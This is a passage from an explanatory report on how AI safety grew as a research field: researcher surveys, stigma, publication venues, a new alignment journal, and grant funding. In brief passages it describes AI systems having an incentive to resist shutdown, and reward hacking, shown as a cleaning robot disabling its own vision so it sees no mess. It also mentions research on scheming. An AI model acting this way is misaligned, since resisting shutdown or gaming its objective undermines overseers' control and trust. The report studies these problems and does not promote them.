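Gates put two arguments to the researchers, who were divided on both. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Some who disagreed expected ordinary development to solve the problem, while others expected testing to catch failures before release. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Those who disagreed mostly thought that designers would not give a system such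 goals or that somebody would be supervising it.

Gates asked 55 of the researchers whether they would consider working on alignment and got an answer, and 13 (24%) were potentially interested. However, Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments. The share falls to 13% if everyone without a recorded answer would have said no. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who were not interested had other priorities and skills, wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems, or felt too far from the forefront of research to be useful.

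Gates does not list fear of colleagues' opinions among the main reasons. People don't always admit to this fear, even in an anonymous interview, and 14 of the 97 interviewees would not let Gates share an anonymised transcript. Still, the wish for a specific question and for examples in real systems sounds like what a researcher would want from any new topic.

Five to six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Some may have overstated the effect to please the interviewer. But if a single conversation changed the beliefs of even a quarter of them, many had probably never thought the question through. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. This is close to what Krueger found in Montreal nine years earlier. It doesn't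 fit well with the idea that researchers had weighed the arguments and rejected them, or that most were secretly worried all along. The gap between 51% and 15% also suggests that it is easier to change researchers' minds than to change what they do.

### Did worried researchers keep quiet?

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that fear of seeming odd had slowed the spread of concern. He was replying to a suggestion that people can't see the harm in a job that pays their salary. Bensinger thought this was only a small part of the explanation, since ML researchers had other good job options and could have talked about AGI far more without coming close to resigning.

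The larger problem, in his view, was that ML researchers who became worried usually didn't speak up loudly among colleagues. AGI sounds weird, and nobody wants to be the weird outsider. Colleagues might also hear the worry as an attack on their field. Scientists have little practice forecasting technology or holding back research because of its long-term effects, so a worried researcher had no respectable role to play. Bensinger added that people in ML wanted AI to sound important but also wanted to sound sober themselves. They avoided this conflict by arguing over the term AGI, promising vague benefits such as a cure for cancer, or saying that the future was not a scientist's business.

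Such silence could sustain itself. Suppose that 30 of a department's 100 researchers are privately worried, but only three say so. Their colleagues conclude that worry is rare and eccentric, which gives the other 27 a reason to stay quiet. The stigma can last even if hardly anyone in the department would think less of a worried colleague.

Some evidence supports Bensinger. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers at AI Impacts, told Heaven that she had thought superintelligence was something "you definitely shouldn't mention" if you wanted people to take you seriously in public. In interviews, Gates also found a good deal of private sympathy for the arguments, perhaps more than ML researchers' public statements would have suggested.

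The weakness of Bensinger's argument is that a researcher's silence doesn't reveal its cause. Someone who expects AGI in 200 years will also call it a problem for someday. Bensinger didn't count the researchers who privately agreed but stayed silent, and he worked for an organisation that existed because of the argument he thought researchers were avoiding. One reader, who had worked at a large technology company, suggested a more ordinary cause. Colleagues there were absorbed in everyday technical problems and found it so hard to make a model do anything useful that they couldn't imagine one improving itself.

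Bensinger's argument, even if correct, is more about conversation than careers. He thought most ML researchers knew so little about the case for AI risk that possibly having to leave a job was not yet their next obstacle. In the entry model's terms, his view implies that stigma was limiting concern, and that few people were concerned enough to weigh the career penalty.

### Reasons to be unpersuaded

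Researchers who ignored AI risk in 2012 may have found the case weak. The arguments concerned systems that nobody had built and relied on reasoning about what an ideal agent would want, so there was no experiment to run. Krueger thinks the objections he heard were poor, and the one about whales certainly was. But people often give bad reasons in conversation for sensible doubts, and ML researchers had good reason to trust experimental results over long chains of argument.

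Another reason not to work on AI risk was that AGI seemed distant. In 2010, it was far from obvious that known methods would work as well as they later did when run on faster computers with more data. Ng compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was granting that the problem might one day be real but denying that anyone should work on it now. This was a fair point for someone who thought AGI was a century away. The interviews support this explanation too, because researchers who accepted the arguments about risk were quite likely to expect AGI as well.

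Others thought the concern did harm by crowding out better ones. Among philosophers, Daniel Dennett considered it a distraction from more immediate threats, and Alfred Nordmann held that ethical concern is scarce and people shouldn't direct it at unlikely futures. Researchers who studied bias in existing systems had a similar complaint. In Gates's sample, 17 people said they worried more about misuse of AI than about AGI with the wrong goals.

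Some people distrusted those making the case for AI risk. The early arguments came from a nonprofit outside the universities that received money from the investor Peter Thiel. One critic on the movement's own forum complained of derogatory remarks about academia and peer review, and thought that outsiders with an extraordinary idea should first ask experts to check it. This suspicion continued in later years. The Logic's *Doom Inc*, an investigation of what it calls a well-funded movement to make people fear AI, quotes a 2023 email in which the Future of Life Institute called it essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate" about AI's worst risks. Supporters would read this as a frank admission that the topic still lacked legitimacy, and sceptics as a publicity plan.

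AI has since advanced much faster than the doubters expected. Legg told TIME that more than two decades earlier he had put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and that Hinton and Bengio had both "thought I was pretty crazy"; neither thinks so now. But the doubters' error doesn't show that career worries misled them, because an honest, reasonable forecast can still be wrong.

Bengio dismissed the risk when Krueger raised it, although he was a senior professor and a leader of the most successful movement in AI and had little to fear. Career insecurity can't explain that, but pride in his own work might. After Bengio began warning about AI in public in 2023, he told TIME for its profile *Yoshua Bengio* that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realise that his life's work might be catastrophic.

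### Ridicule and career harm

Legg and Krueger give good evidence of ridicule, and Krueger gives some evidence of fear. Neither describes a particular researcher who lost a job, a grant or a student for worrying about AI. Such cases may still have existed, because hiring committees and grant panels rarely publish their reasons, and a student who avoids the topic to protect their career leaves no record of a rejection. Proving that concern about AI risk hurt careers would require something like a comparison of applicants with equally good records, some of whom had declared an interest in AI risk.

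Krueger's own career went well. He stayed in the Montreal group for his doctorate until 2021, and one of his supervisors was the man he had argued with. He then became an assistant professor at Cambridge and later returned to Montreal at the same rank, according to MATS's profile *David Krueger*. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, appointed him to one of its AI chairs in 2025, according to its own profile *David Krueger*. He is only one person, and he might have done even better with a more conventional topic. People whose careers ended early are also much less likely to write memoirs about them. Still, he was about as open about his views as a student could be, and they did not keep him out of the profession.

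Fear that speaking out about AI risk would ruin their careers can keep researchers away from the field even if no one's career has been ruined. If the fear was much larger than the real danger, a few visible examples of people who spoke up and got good jobs could have greatly reduced it. Before 2020, few people were senior enough to serve as examples.

At DeepMind, job applicants could make a bad impression by dismissing AGI rather than by taking it seriously. Legg told TIME that in interviews he would bring up how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it posed to see how applicants reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He considered being comfortable with it an important quality.

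### Who could afford the risk

The entry model's first prediction is that outsiders, students and people with secure jobs enter first. The early names fit this well. Yudkowsky had no academic career to damage. Bostrom's reputation depended on philosophers, and Hawking's and Tegmark's on physicists. Krueger was a master's student. Russell had tenure and a famous textbook. Legg worked as a software engineer before starting a PhD in 2003 under Marcus Hutter, who himself worked on the theory of superintelligent machines. Legg was a postdoctoral researcher when he met Hassabis in 2009, and they founded a company a year later, so he never had to seek tenure. None of these people was an ML professor awaiting a tenure decision, which is also what the model predicts.

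This is weaker support than it looks. These people are well known partly because they spoke early, and a longer list might include assistant professors whom nobody remembers. Outsiders would have come first even without a penalty, because the idea began outside ML and took time to enter it. Students might also have outnumbered untenured professors without a penalty, since there are many more students and they have fewer settled opinions than their teachers.

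Researchers with secure jobs are the better test, and most of them did not behave as a fear of career damage would predict. If that fear had been the main thing holding back a large number of worried researchers, many tenured ML professors should have followed Russell soon after 2013, but few did. Changing research topic would have been hard for them, but they could have said they were worried without changing topic. Bengio was free to say whatever he liked on the radio in 2015, and he told listeners not to worry.

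## Where could AI safety research be published, and did it count?

A researcher who worried about AI and was willing to say so still needed somewhere to publish. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks, an ML researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave rough figures for the pressure to publish. PhD students at the top American universities led a median of two papers at the top conferences during their degrees. Those who became professors at such universities usually had at least eight papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR by graduation.

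A student aiming for eight papers in five or six years has to publish one about every eight months, and can't easily spend a year on work that those conferences might not accept. For much of the field's history, a lot of AI safety research appeared in forum posts and workshop papers, and forum posts and most workshop papers don't count toward the total.

### From essays to a forum

The first people in AI safety mostly wrote for each other and for the public. Yudkowsky wrote essays online, and his institute published its own technical reports. Bostrom published as a philosopher. Celia Ford, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, traces the popularity of his best-known thought experiment, an AI that turns everything into paperclips, to a 2003 philosophy paper. Publishing outside ML didn't hurt Yudkowsky or Bostrom, since neither wanted a job in an ML department, but an ML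 student with the same publications would have struggled to get one.

Around 2015, researchers interested in the theory of ideal agents began using the Agent Foundations Forum. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, a broader site of that name replaced it, opening as a test version in July 2018 and launching officially on 29 October. The founders wanted leading researchers to discuss new ideas there and newcomers to join in. In a statement quoted by EA Forum, they said they might have invested in a conference or journal two decades earlier, but thought the internet had made a forum the better choice.

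The Alignment Forum also restricts membership. New members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and the moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough. An ML professor would therefore have had to earn that trust as a newcomer, and it would have counted for little at the professor's university.

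### Workshops, conference tracks and preprints

Workshops are small meetings attached to a larger conference. They accept unfinished work, and many are non-archival, so a paper there doesn't count as formally published and its authors can submit it elsewhere. For example, an alignment workshop at ICML 2026 took position papers and work in progress, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, a listings site. Workshops let a student meet people and try out an idea. But the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue that opened in 2026, complained that workshops filter papers poorly, cost a lot to attend and don't provide the formal publications that a career requires.

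The main AI conferences accepted some safety research. The NeurIPS 2021 call for papers listed some safety-related subjects among many others. Hendrycks went through that year's papers by hand and judged about 2% to be related to safety, a share he thought should be above 30%. AAAI, which runs a large general AI conference, gave AI alignment its own track at the 2026 meeting. A separate track makes it more likely that a reviewer knows the subject.

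The quickest route is a preprint, a paper that its authors post online before any review, usually on arXiv. Other researchers can find and cite it at once, though a hiring committee can see that nobody has reviewed it. People who were used to forums disagreed about how hard it was to post on arXiv. One said that a post that already looked like a paper could take less than an hour to submit. Another believed that arXiv's moderators didn't want such posts. A third rewrote and expanded two pieces before submitting them and thought the effort was clearly worthwhile.

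### Old worries as machine learning problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a preprint that Amodei, Olah and four colleagues posted in June 2016, did a great deal to make safety look like a normal ML subject. It set out five problems that they considered ready for experiments. The six worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so ML researchers couldn't dismiss them as outsiders. They mentioned superintelligent agents mainly to explain why they would not discuss such extreme scenarios, which they argued were unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation.

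An ML system learns by improving its score on an objective function, a formula for how well it is doing. Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer has one objective in mind but the system produces harmful results the designer did not expect. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in the design and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

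| Problem | Source of the accident | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective is wrong | Knock over a vase because cleaning is faster that way |
| Reward hacking | The objective is wrong | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective often costs too much | Throw away a phone because it can rarely ask who owns what |
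| Safe exploration | The system does harm while learning | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see if it helps |
| Distributional shift | The training data differ from real conditions | Use office cleaning methods on a factory floor |

The vase shows how the restatement worked. Bostrom's paperclip AI destroys everything else because its goal mentions only paperclips. The robot knocks over the vase because its goal mentions only cleaning. A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but an office contains too many other things to list. A more general solution is to penalise any change, by subtracting from the robot's reward a term that grows with

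d(sᵢ, s₀),

the distance between the present state of the room, sᵢ, and its state at the start, s₀.

Amodei and colleagues explained why penalizing a robot for any change to the room fails. The robot would try to prevent every change, including those that people make. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but doing nothing may be dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the difference between two states of the room is measured, which determines whether a spinning fan counts as constant or as always changing.

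"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discussed penalising influence, so that a robot would avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it never meant to spill any. An existing measure, called empowerment, captures how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. But it tracks how precisely the agent can control its surroundings, not how large its effects are. A button that cuts power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because it can only be pressed or not pressed.

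An ML researcher can try to reduce each of these failures and test whether the attempt worked. A reviewer who finds superintelligence silly can still judge whether a new penalty stops a simulated robot from breaking vases. Many papers had already been published on safe exploration and distributional shift, so a newcomer could find earlier methods to beat and reviewers who knew them. Side effects and reward hacking had less earlier work to build on.

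In the entry model's terms, the restatement reduced the career penalty because a student could now work on reward hacking without telling anyone what they thought about human extinction. This fits Krueger's experience that colleagues became more polite about safety around 2016, while discussing extinction remained close to taboo.

The preprint was certainly influential, but it is harder to show that it brought people into the field. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe chose to criticize it because researchers cite its categories so often, and Roytburg credits it with turning the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. But Juric and colleagues date the rise in safety research to 2015, the year before the preprint appeared, and in 2019 safety still made up only 0.3% of papers at the three main conferences. That count probably misses some relevant work,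 since a paper on distributional shift need not mention safety. Even so, if a shortage of publishable problems had been the main obstacle, the share should have risen sooner.

Hendrycks argued more generally that ML researchers make progress on whatever they can measure. Given a clear goal and a benchmark (a standard test with a score), they will compete to raise the score. The benchmark lets them compare methods and see small improvements. He thought safety research needed clear goals and benchmarks too, and he warned against turning it into applied mathematics, because deep learning had advanced mostly by trial and error.

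He was also wary of measures that depend on human judges, who are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and whose use often requires approval from a university ethics board. By this standard, robustness against hostile inputs is a good subject for a paper. Consistent with this, robustness was the largest safety topic at conferences from 2020 to 2022. He had the impression that ML researchers were becoming more accepting of "safety" because they associated it with robustness and reliability.

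A researcher can raise a benchmark score without making any system safer. Roytburg cites a 2024 paper, which Hendrycks himself co-wrote, on whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety at all. Navaie (2026) makes a deeper objection in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Ordinary ML research tries to show that a system can do something, while alignment research has to show that a system won't do something, even under pressure. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for ordinary ML research, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% matters most. Researchers who choose safety problems because they are publishable may therefore drift away from the problems that first worried them.

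### Why some researchers didn't submit

By 2023, an alignment researcher had several respectable places to send a paper, but many of those outside universities were not using them. Krueger had urged some of them to, and in *Publish or perish* (2023) he condensed several conversations into three reasons they gave:

1. They could simply talk to each other, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.
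2. They didn't know how to write ML papers.
3. They were too busy with other things, and nobody wanted to do it.

These researchers could do without papers because the people paying them didn't require any. Krueger called this an incentive problem and suggested that funders make their money conditional on work that outsiders could read and assess. Nobody in this account complains that reviewers had rejected their work.

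He also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to work on their topic has to come and talk to them, and more skilled competitors stay away. In a footnote, he said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. Readers found the idea far-fetched, since anyone can read forum posts for free and researchers who don't publish formally get fewer citations and less credit. One reader proposed that people exaggerate the downsides of academic papers because writing them is boring and frustrating. That seems enough to explain why they don't publish.

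People disagreed more seriously about how much writing for a conference would hold back research. One full-time alignment researcher estimated that, for some people and projects, it would cut useful work by half or more, particularly if it affected the choice of topic. Another commenter replied that this was the wrong calculation because most of the benefit of a publication goes to other people, so researchers who consider only what they themselves gain and lose will publish too little. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how much the field lost.

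Safety research posted on LessWrong lost some potential readers in ML. An ML researcher who agreed with Krueger often found LessWrong posts even harder to understand than academic papers, and had heard the same from colleagues. Another commenter, in the longer discussion of *Publish or perish*, had shown posts to people in ML. Some had never heard of the author and assumed the author was unknown for a reason. Others couldn't connect the text to code or mathematics well enough to say it was wrong. The commenter also warned that researchers who don't publish are shut out of jobs, funding and conferences.

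The separate system spared the people inside it from the judgement of ML committees, but it made entry harder for ML researchers outside it, who had the training the field lacked. To join, they had to learn a second literature with its own jargon, and the posts they wrote there would help little if they later applied for university jobs.

Krueger was describing people outside universities and the large companies, and his description is now dated. Readers who replied to Ford's article in Transformer said that most participants in the MATS fellowship now publish at a main conference and that criticism of the field's insularity was a few years out of date, and the conference counts support them.

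### Safety and ethics

If separate venues divide researchers, we should see a division between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and harm in existing systems. AI ethics has its own specialist conferences, and many of its researchers think concern about extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing to people. Safety researchers often find the ethics field's recommendations too vague for an engineer to act on.

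Roytburg's finding that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one field comes from papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg used keywords and then a language model to narrow 102,329 papers down to 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. Roytburg then checked how many pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other in five steps, going from co-author to co-author. 16.9% of pairs could, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random, so the two groups are farther apart than expected by chance, but not dramatically.

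Roytburg also argues that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so nearly all of this concentration would exist in the same network without any divide. The fields also don't look closed to each other, since 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample had work that matched terms from both.

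Roytburg's study covers only conference proceedings, so the Alignment Forum can't explain why safety and ethics researchers mostly write with people in their own field. Roytburg attributes this to separate conferences, funding streams and university departments, but did not measure the effects of any of them. Researchers in any two specialities mostly write within their own, and without a comparison, such as between computer vision and language processing, it is hard to know whether safety and ethics are unusual.

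For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases in November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential works. They ended up with 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons.

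They may be right, but their method helped produce this picture. They acknowledge leaving out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the writing on existential risk appeared. Their review also shows what the forum's users gave up, since two scholars could survey the peer-reviewed literature on AI safety carefully and at length without reading the site where many alignment researchers worked out their ideas.

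A stronger claim is that safety and ethics rewarded different people. This is plausible because researchers with different co-authors and conferences also tend to have different reviewers and recommendation writers. *Concrete Problems* may have widened the gap by locating accidents in a system's technical design, which suits people who build systems better than people who study the institutions that use them. Raji and Dobbe tested three of the paper's categories against real cases and looked for aspects of the harm that the categories didn't cover. But neither Roytburg nor Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compared hiring, promotion or grants in the two fields, so the claim remains untested.

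### Is peer review worth the wait?

Many safety researchers think peer review is too slow for their subject. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in any other field. AAAI's alignment track had a similar timetable, with papers due on 1 August 2025 and final decisions on 8 November. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects AGI within two years may think there is no time to stand around writing.

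Peer review is also unreliable. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS split their reviewers into two committees and gave both the same tenth of the submissions. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 57%. Random decisions would have produced 77.5%. Reviewers are unpaid, and enough of them now have chatbots do their reviews that ICML has published a statement condemning the practice.

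For a student, this makes a career partly a lottery. Suppose a decent paper has a 43% chance each time its author submits it. The chance that at least one of three conferences takes it is

1 − 0.57³ ≈ 81%,

but three rounds can take a year, and the student is supposed to produce a paper every eight months.

These complaints apply to all of ML, and other ML researchers submit anyway because their careers depend on it. Speed is a good reason to post a preprint before submitting, which is already normal practice. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Ford that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. Authors therefore need the conference mainly for their CVs rather than to spread their results, and a researcher whose employer doesn't ask for conference papers has less reason to submit. Company staff may also need their employer's permission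 to publish.

Peer review might also improve the research itself. Ford reports that specialists in language processing are frustrated with newcomers to interpretability who ignore mainstream venues and then rediscover existing methods. A competent reviewer would catch such repetition. Other critics compare research on scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals) with the ape language studies of fifty years ago, when hopeful researchers read too much into what they saw. Reviewers from outside a close-knit group might notice this mistake sooner than its members would.

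Reviewers seldom repeat an experiment, though. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations in some detail. One person classified the papers, and with such a small sample the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. If the result holds in the larger sample Navaie is preparing, alignment research lacks independent checks, which neither forums nor conferences normally provide.

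### A journal for alignment

In 2026, a group of researchers set out to create a publication for alignment research with the speed of a forum and the standing of a journal. Their first announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, described peer review in alignment as fragmented and blamed a shortage of good reviewing on poor incentives. They planned to address the shortage by paying reviewers.

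In April, the founders expected to pay between $500 and $2,000 per review. One possible scheme started at $100 plus $20 a page, doubled that for an excellent review, and added $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. The reviewer who wrote a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses would get another $300. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and with the summary, would then earn

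2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500.

The founders considered roughly $3,000 per paper reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They had tried smaller payments for the proceedings of a 2025 conference, where reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies. They also worried that reviewers might quarrel over what counts as excellent, that other academics might find the payments suspicious, and that some government employees and foreign students could not accept them.

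The scope that the Alignment Journal announced in September is almost the reverse of Hendrycks's advice. A paper must make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem, an impossibility result or a precise conceptual argument. The editors will reject benchmark papers without review, as well as tests of AI systems that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance. They want the abstract work that ML conferences are least likely to take. For now they are also unlikely to review papers on ethics, governance or the effects of AI on society, so the journal will do little to bring safety and ethics together.

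Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at Yudkowsky's institute. The seven advisers include Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's PhD, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI. Finding this many established academics willing to be publicly associated with such a project would have been hard twenty years earlier.

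MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was accepting submissions from everyone, as its founders had planned for that month. According to its website, the journal pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and is reviewing a paper about letting AI agents approve each other's actions. A week later, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) also began to take submissions all year round. Its editors explained that a single annual deadline had sometimes forced them to assign reviewers by availability rather than expertise, so dissatisfaction with conference reviewing extends beyond safety research.

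It is too early to know whether hiring committees will count a paper in the new journal. Its articles will have the permanent identifiers that universities expect, and mathematicians and philosophers, who are used to journals, may value it sooner than ML departments do. But authors can't publish the same work at a conference afterwards. That restriction matters less to a tenured professor than to a student who needs eight conference papers and would be giving up a chance at one of them for a journal with no reputation yet. Safety had already reached 8.3% of papers at the main ML conferences by the middle of 2026, so the journal came too late to have contributed to the field's rapid growth.

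## Which grants and new institutions drew researchers in?

Outside AI companies, safety researchers have mostly depended on a few private donors for their salaries. The largest donor began funding the field in 2015 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. But a grant draws in only researchers who would otherwise have done something else, and a list of recipients doesn't show which ones those were.

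### Institutes outside the AI departments

The earliest paid jobs in AI safety were at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Donors funded both, and neither belonged to an AI department. An ML researcher who joined one had to leave the usual career path, so these institutes suited people who were already convinced that AI safety mattered or had never wanted an ML career.

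These organizations' income depended on the wealth of a few supporters. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that in 2017 MIRI received donations from people who had become rich when cryptocurrency prices soared, and $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). That year, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times what it gave MIRI.

Grants to committed people can still matter because they affect how many hours those people can work. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced $8,700 from the Oxford institute and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute for her existing project. Together, the grants would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. Without them the project might have stopped, though they didn't change what Grace wanted to study.

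### The 2015 conference, letter and grants

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes as a landmark. The open letter that Krueger and Bengio argued about came out the same month. Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind. Musk then promised $10 million for research.

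In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) attributes Musk's decision to this agreement among researchers. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said at the time. If so, the field's respectability came before the money and helped bring it in. But Musk was hardly neutral, since he had already compared AI to summoning a demon, and CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, described him as an adviser.

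Researchers anywhere in the world could apply for the grants. Most of the money was for technical work on AI, and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. Nearly 300 applied, at a time when at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI. So many applications are hard to reconcile with the idea that any link to the subject would ruin a career, even though the call covered much more than existential risk and academics routinely apply for money.

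The institute chose 37 projects and awarded about $7 million. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the grantmaker added $1,186,000 because Musk's money wouldn't cover all the strong proposals. Open Philanthropy also saw the round as the first attempt to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. The winners included Manuela Veloso, Thomas Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, who had each been president of a leading AI association or conference organisation.

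In the entry model, secure senior researchers like these are the ones a modest grant can move. But many of the grants lasted three years and paid only about $60,000 a year on average, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. Myers estimated that it took an extra $1 million a year to move a biologist a short distance. Even if ML researchers are much cheaper to move, a professor could hardly have made safety a main focus on $60,000 a year, so it was more likely one project among several.

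Small budgets may also have kept some people away. The institute told finalists, on the reviewers' advice, that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, and some from leading institutions did withdraw strong proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was part of the reason deep learning, the part of AI that was about to advance fastest, was under-represented among the winners.

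### Would they have done the work anyway?

Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects a year and a half after they began. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the round and had since joined Open Philanthropy's staff, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising to him and would probably not have happened without the money. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a philanthropic and intellectual movement that supplied much of AI safety's early money and many of its early recruits. Those eight recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway, as were the people behind at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy.

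Dewey had little confidence in these judgements, and he was assessing a programme he had worked on. Still, they suggest that between a fifth and a quarter of the grants paid for work that would have happened anyway, and about as many paid for promising work that wouldn't have. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about relabelling, in which researchers describe work they already planned to do as AI safety. Counting grant recipients, or even their papers, would make these researchers look like new entrants to the field.

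Comparing applicants who only just won with applicants who only just lost would be more reliable. The two groups should be similar in ability and interest, so a later difference in what they worked on would probably be due to the grant. The 2015 round offered a chance to try this, because about eight of the winning projects were below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy added money. In its review, Open Philanthropy judged that six of the eight had gone fairly well, but it didn't report on the proposals that missed out on funding. With so few projects, the comparison would have detected only a very large effect.

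Comparing winners with losers would also miss the effect Open Philanthropy hoped for most, which was to make AI safety look more legitimate. Any such effect would have reached both groups, so it would not show up as a difference between them, however large it was. Open Philanthropy believed the round had helped in this way but couldn't say how much. By then, the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Most of the projects began around September 2015, too late to have started the rise in publications that Juric and colleagues date to that year.

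### A Berkeley centre and paid PhDs

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to open the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell. The funder wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field and make the subject easier for researchers to learn. Russell was already convinced of the need for safety research, and Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, describes him as an increasingly strong advocate of it in the years before the grant.

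Seven other professors joined the centre as co-investigators. TerraSwarm (2016), another research programme, lists three from Berkeley, two from Cornell and two from Michigan, including the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel, who was also leading a TerraSwarm project on a different subject. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, too little for eight professors to reorganise their research around. Their joining probably mattered more than the money, because it gave students respected supervisors who wouldn't think the topic was silly. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a larger renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, partly for training students.

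Open Philanthropy also began to pay ML students directly. Its AI Fellowship covered up to five years of a PhD. By 2021 the stipend was $40,000 a year plus tuition, according to Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021). In 2018, Open Philanthropy chose seven fellows from more than 180 applicants. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) reports eight from more than 175. It chose ten from more than 380 in 2020 and only four from 397 in 2021. Another eleven in 2022 brought the total to 40 students across five classes, at a cost of about $8.7 million.

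Most of these students were probably interested in AI safety before they applied. Open Philanthropy selected them partly because they wanted to make the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research, and it welcomed applicants who already had funding. Such students would have done a PhD anyway. The fellowship could still have changed their topic, since a student who doesn't need a supervisor's grant is freer to turn down the supervisor's project.

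Applications to Open Philanthropy's fellowship more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, over two years before ChatGPT, although five years of funding appeals to any student. The later careers of the 393 people it rejected in 2021 could help show whether a lack of fellowships kept students out of AI safety. It didn't if many of them entered the field anyway, but it may have if nearly all of them went into ordinary ML. Their papers and theses are mostly public, so someone with the list of names could find out.

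A much smaller grant may have done more to draw researchers in. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls giving $250,000 in 2019 to a summer programme that some students linked to Stanford wanted to run on the side. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It grew into MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time. A grant more plausibly makes a difference when the project barely exists beforehand. However, Berger chose this example because it succeeded, and such letters seldom mention small grants that led nowhere.

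### What recruits remember

Open Philanthropy also surveyed about 200 people between September and November 2020, asking how they had come into the field. Most worked on or were interested in longtermist causes, which concern humanity's long-term future and include AI safety. Eli Rose described the results on the EA Forum.

On one question, about the few largest influences on each person, organisations received about 40% of the credit, conversations with particular people 30%, books and other writing 15%, and meetup groups and discussion sites 10%. The influences that did well on several measures included 80,000 Hours, university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Donors supported many of these organisations, so their money could have drawn in people who never received a grant.

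On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20. This fits the entry model's prediction about students. It also reflects the sample, because Open Philanthropy looked for people who had become involved fairly recently.

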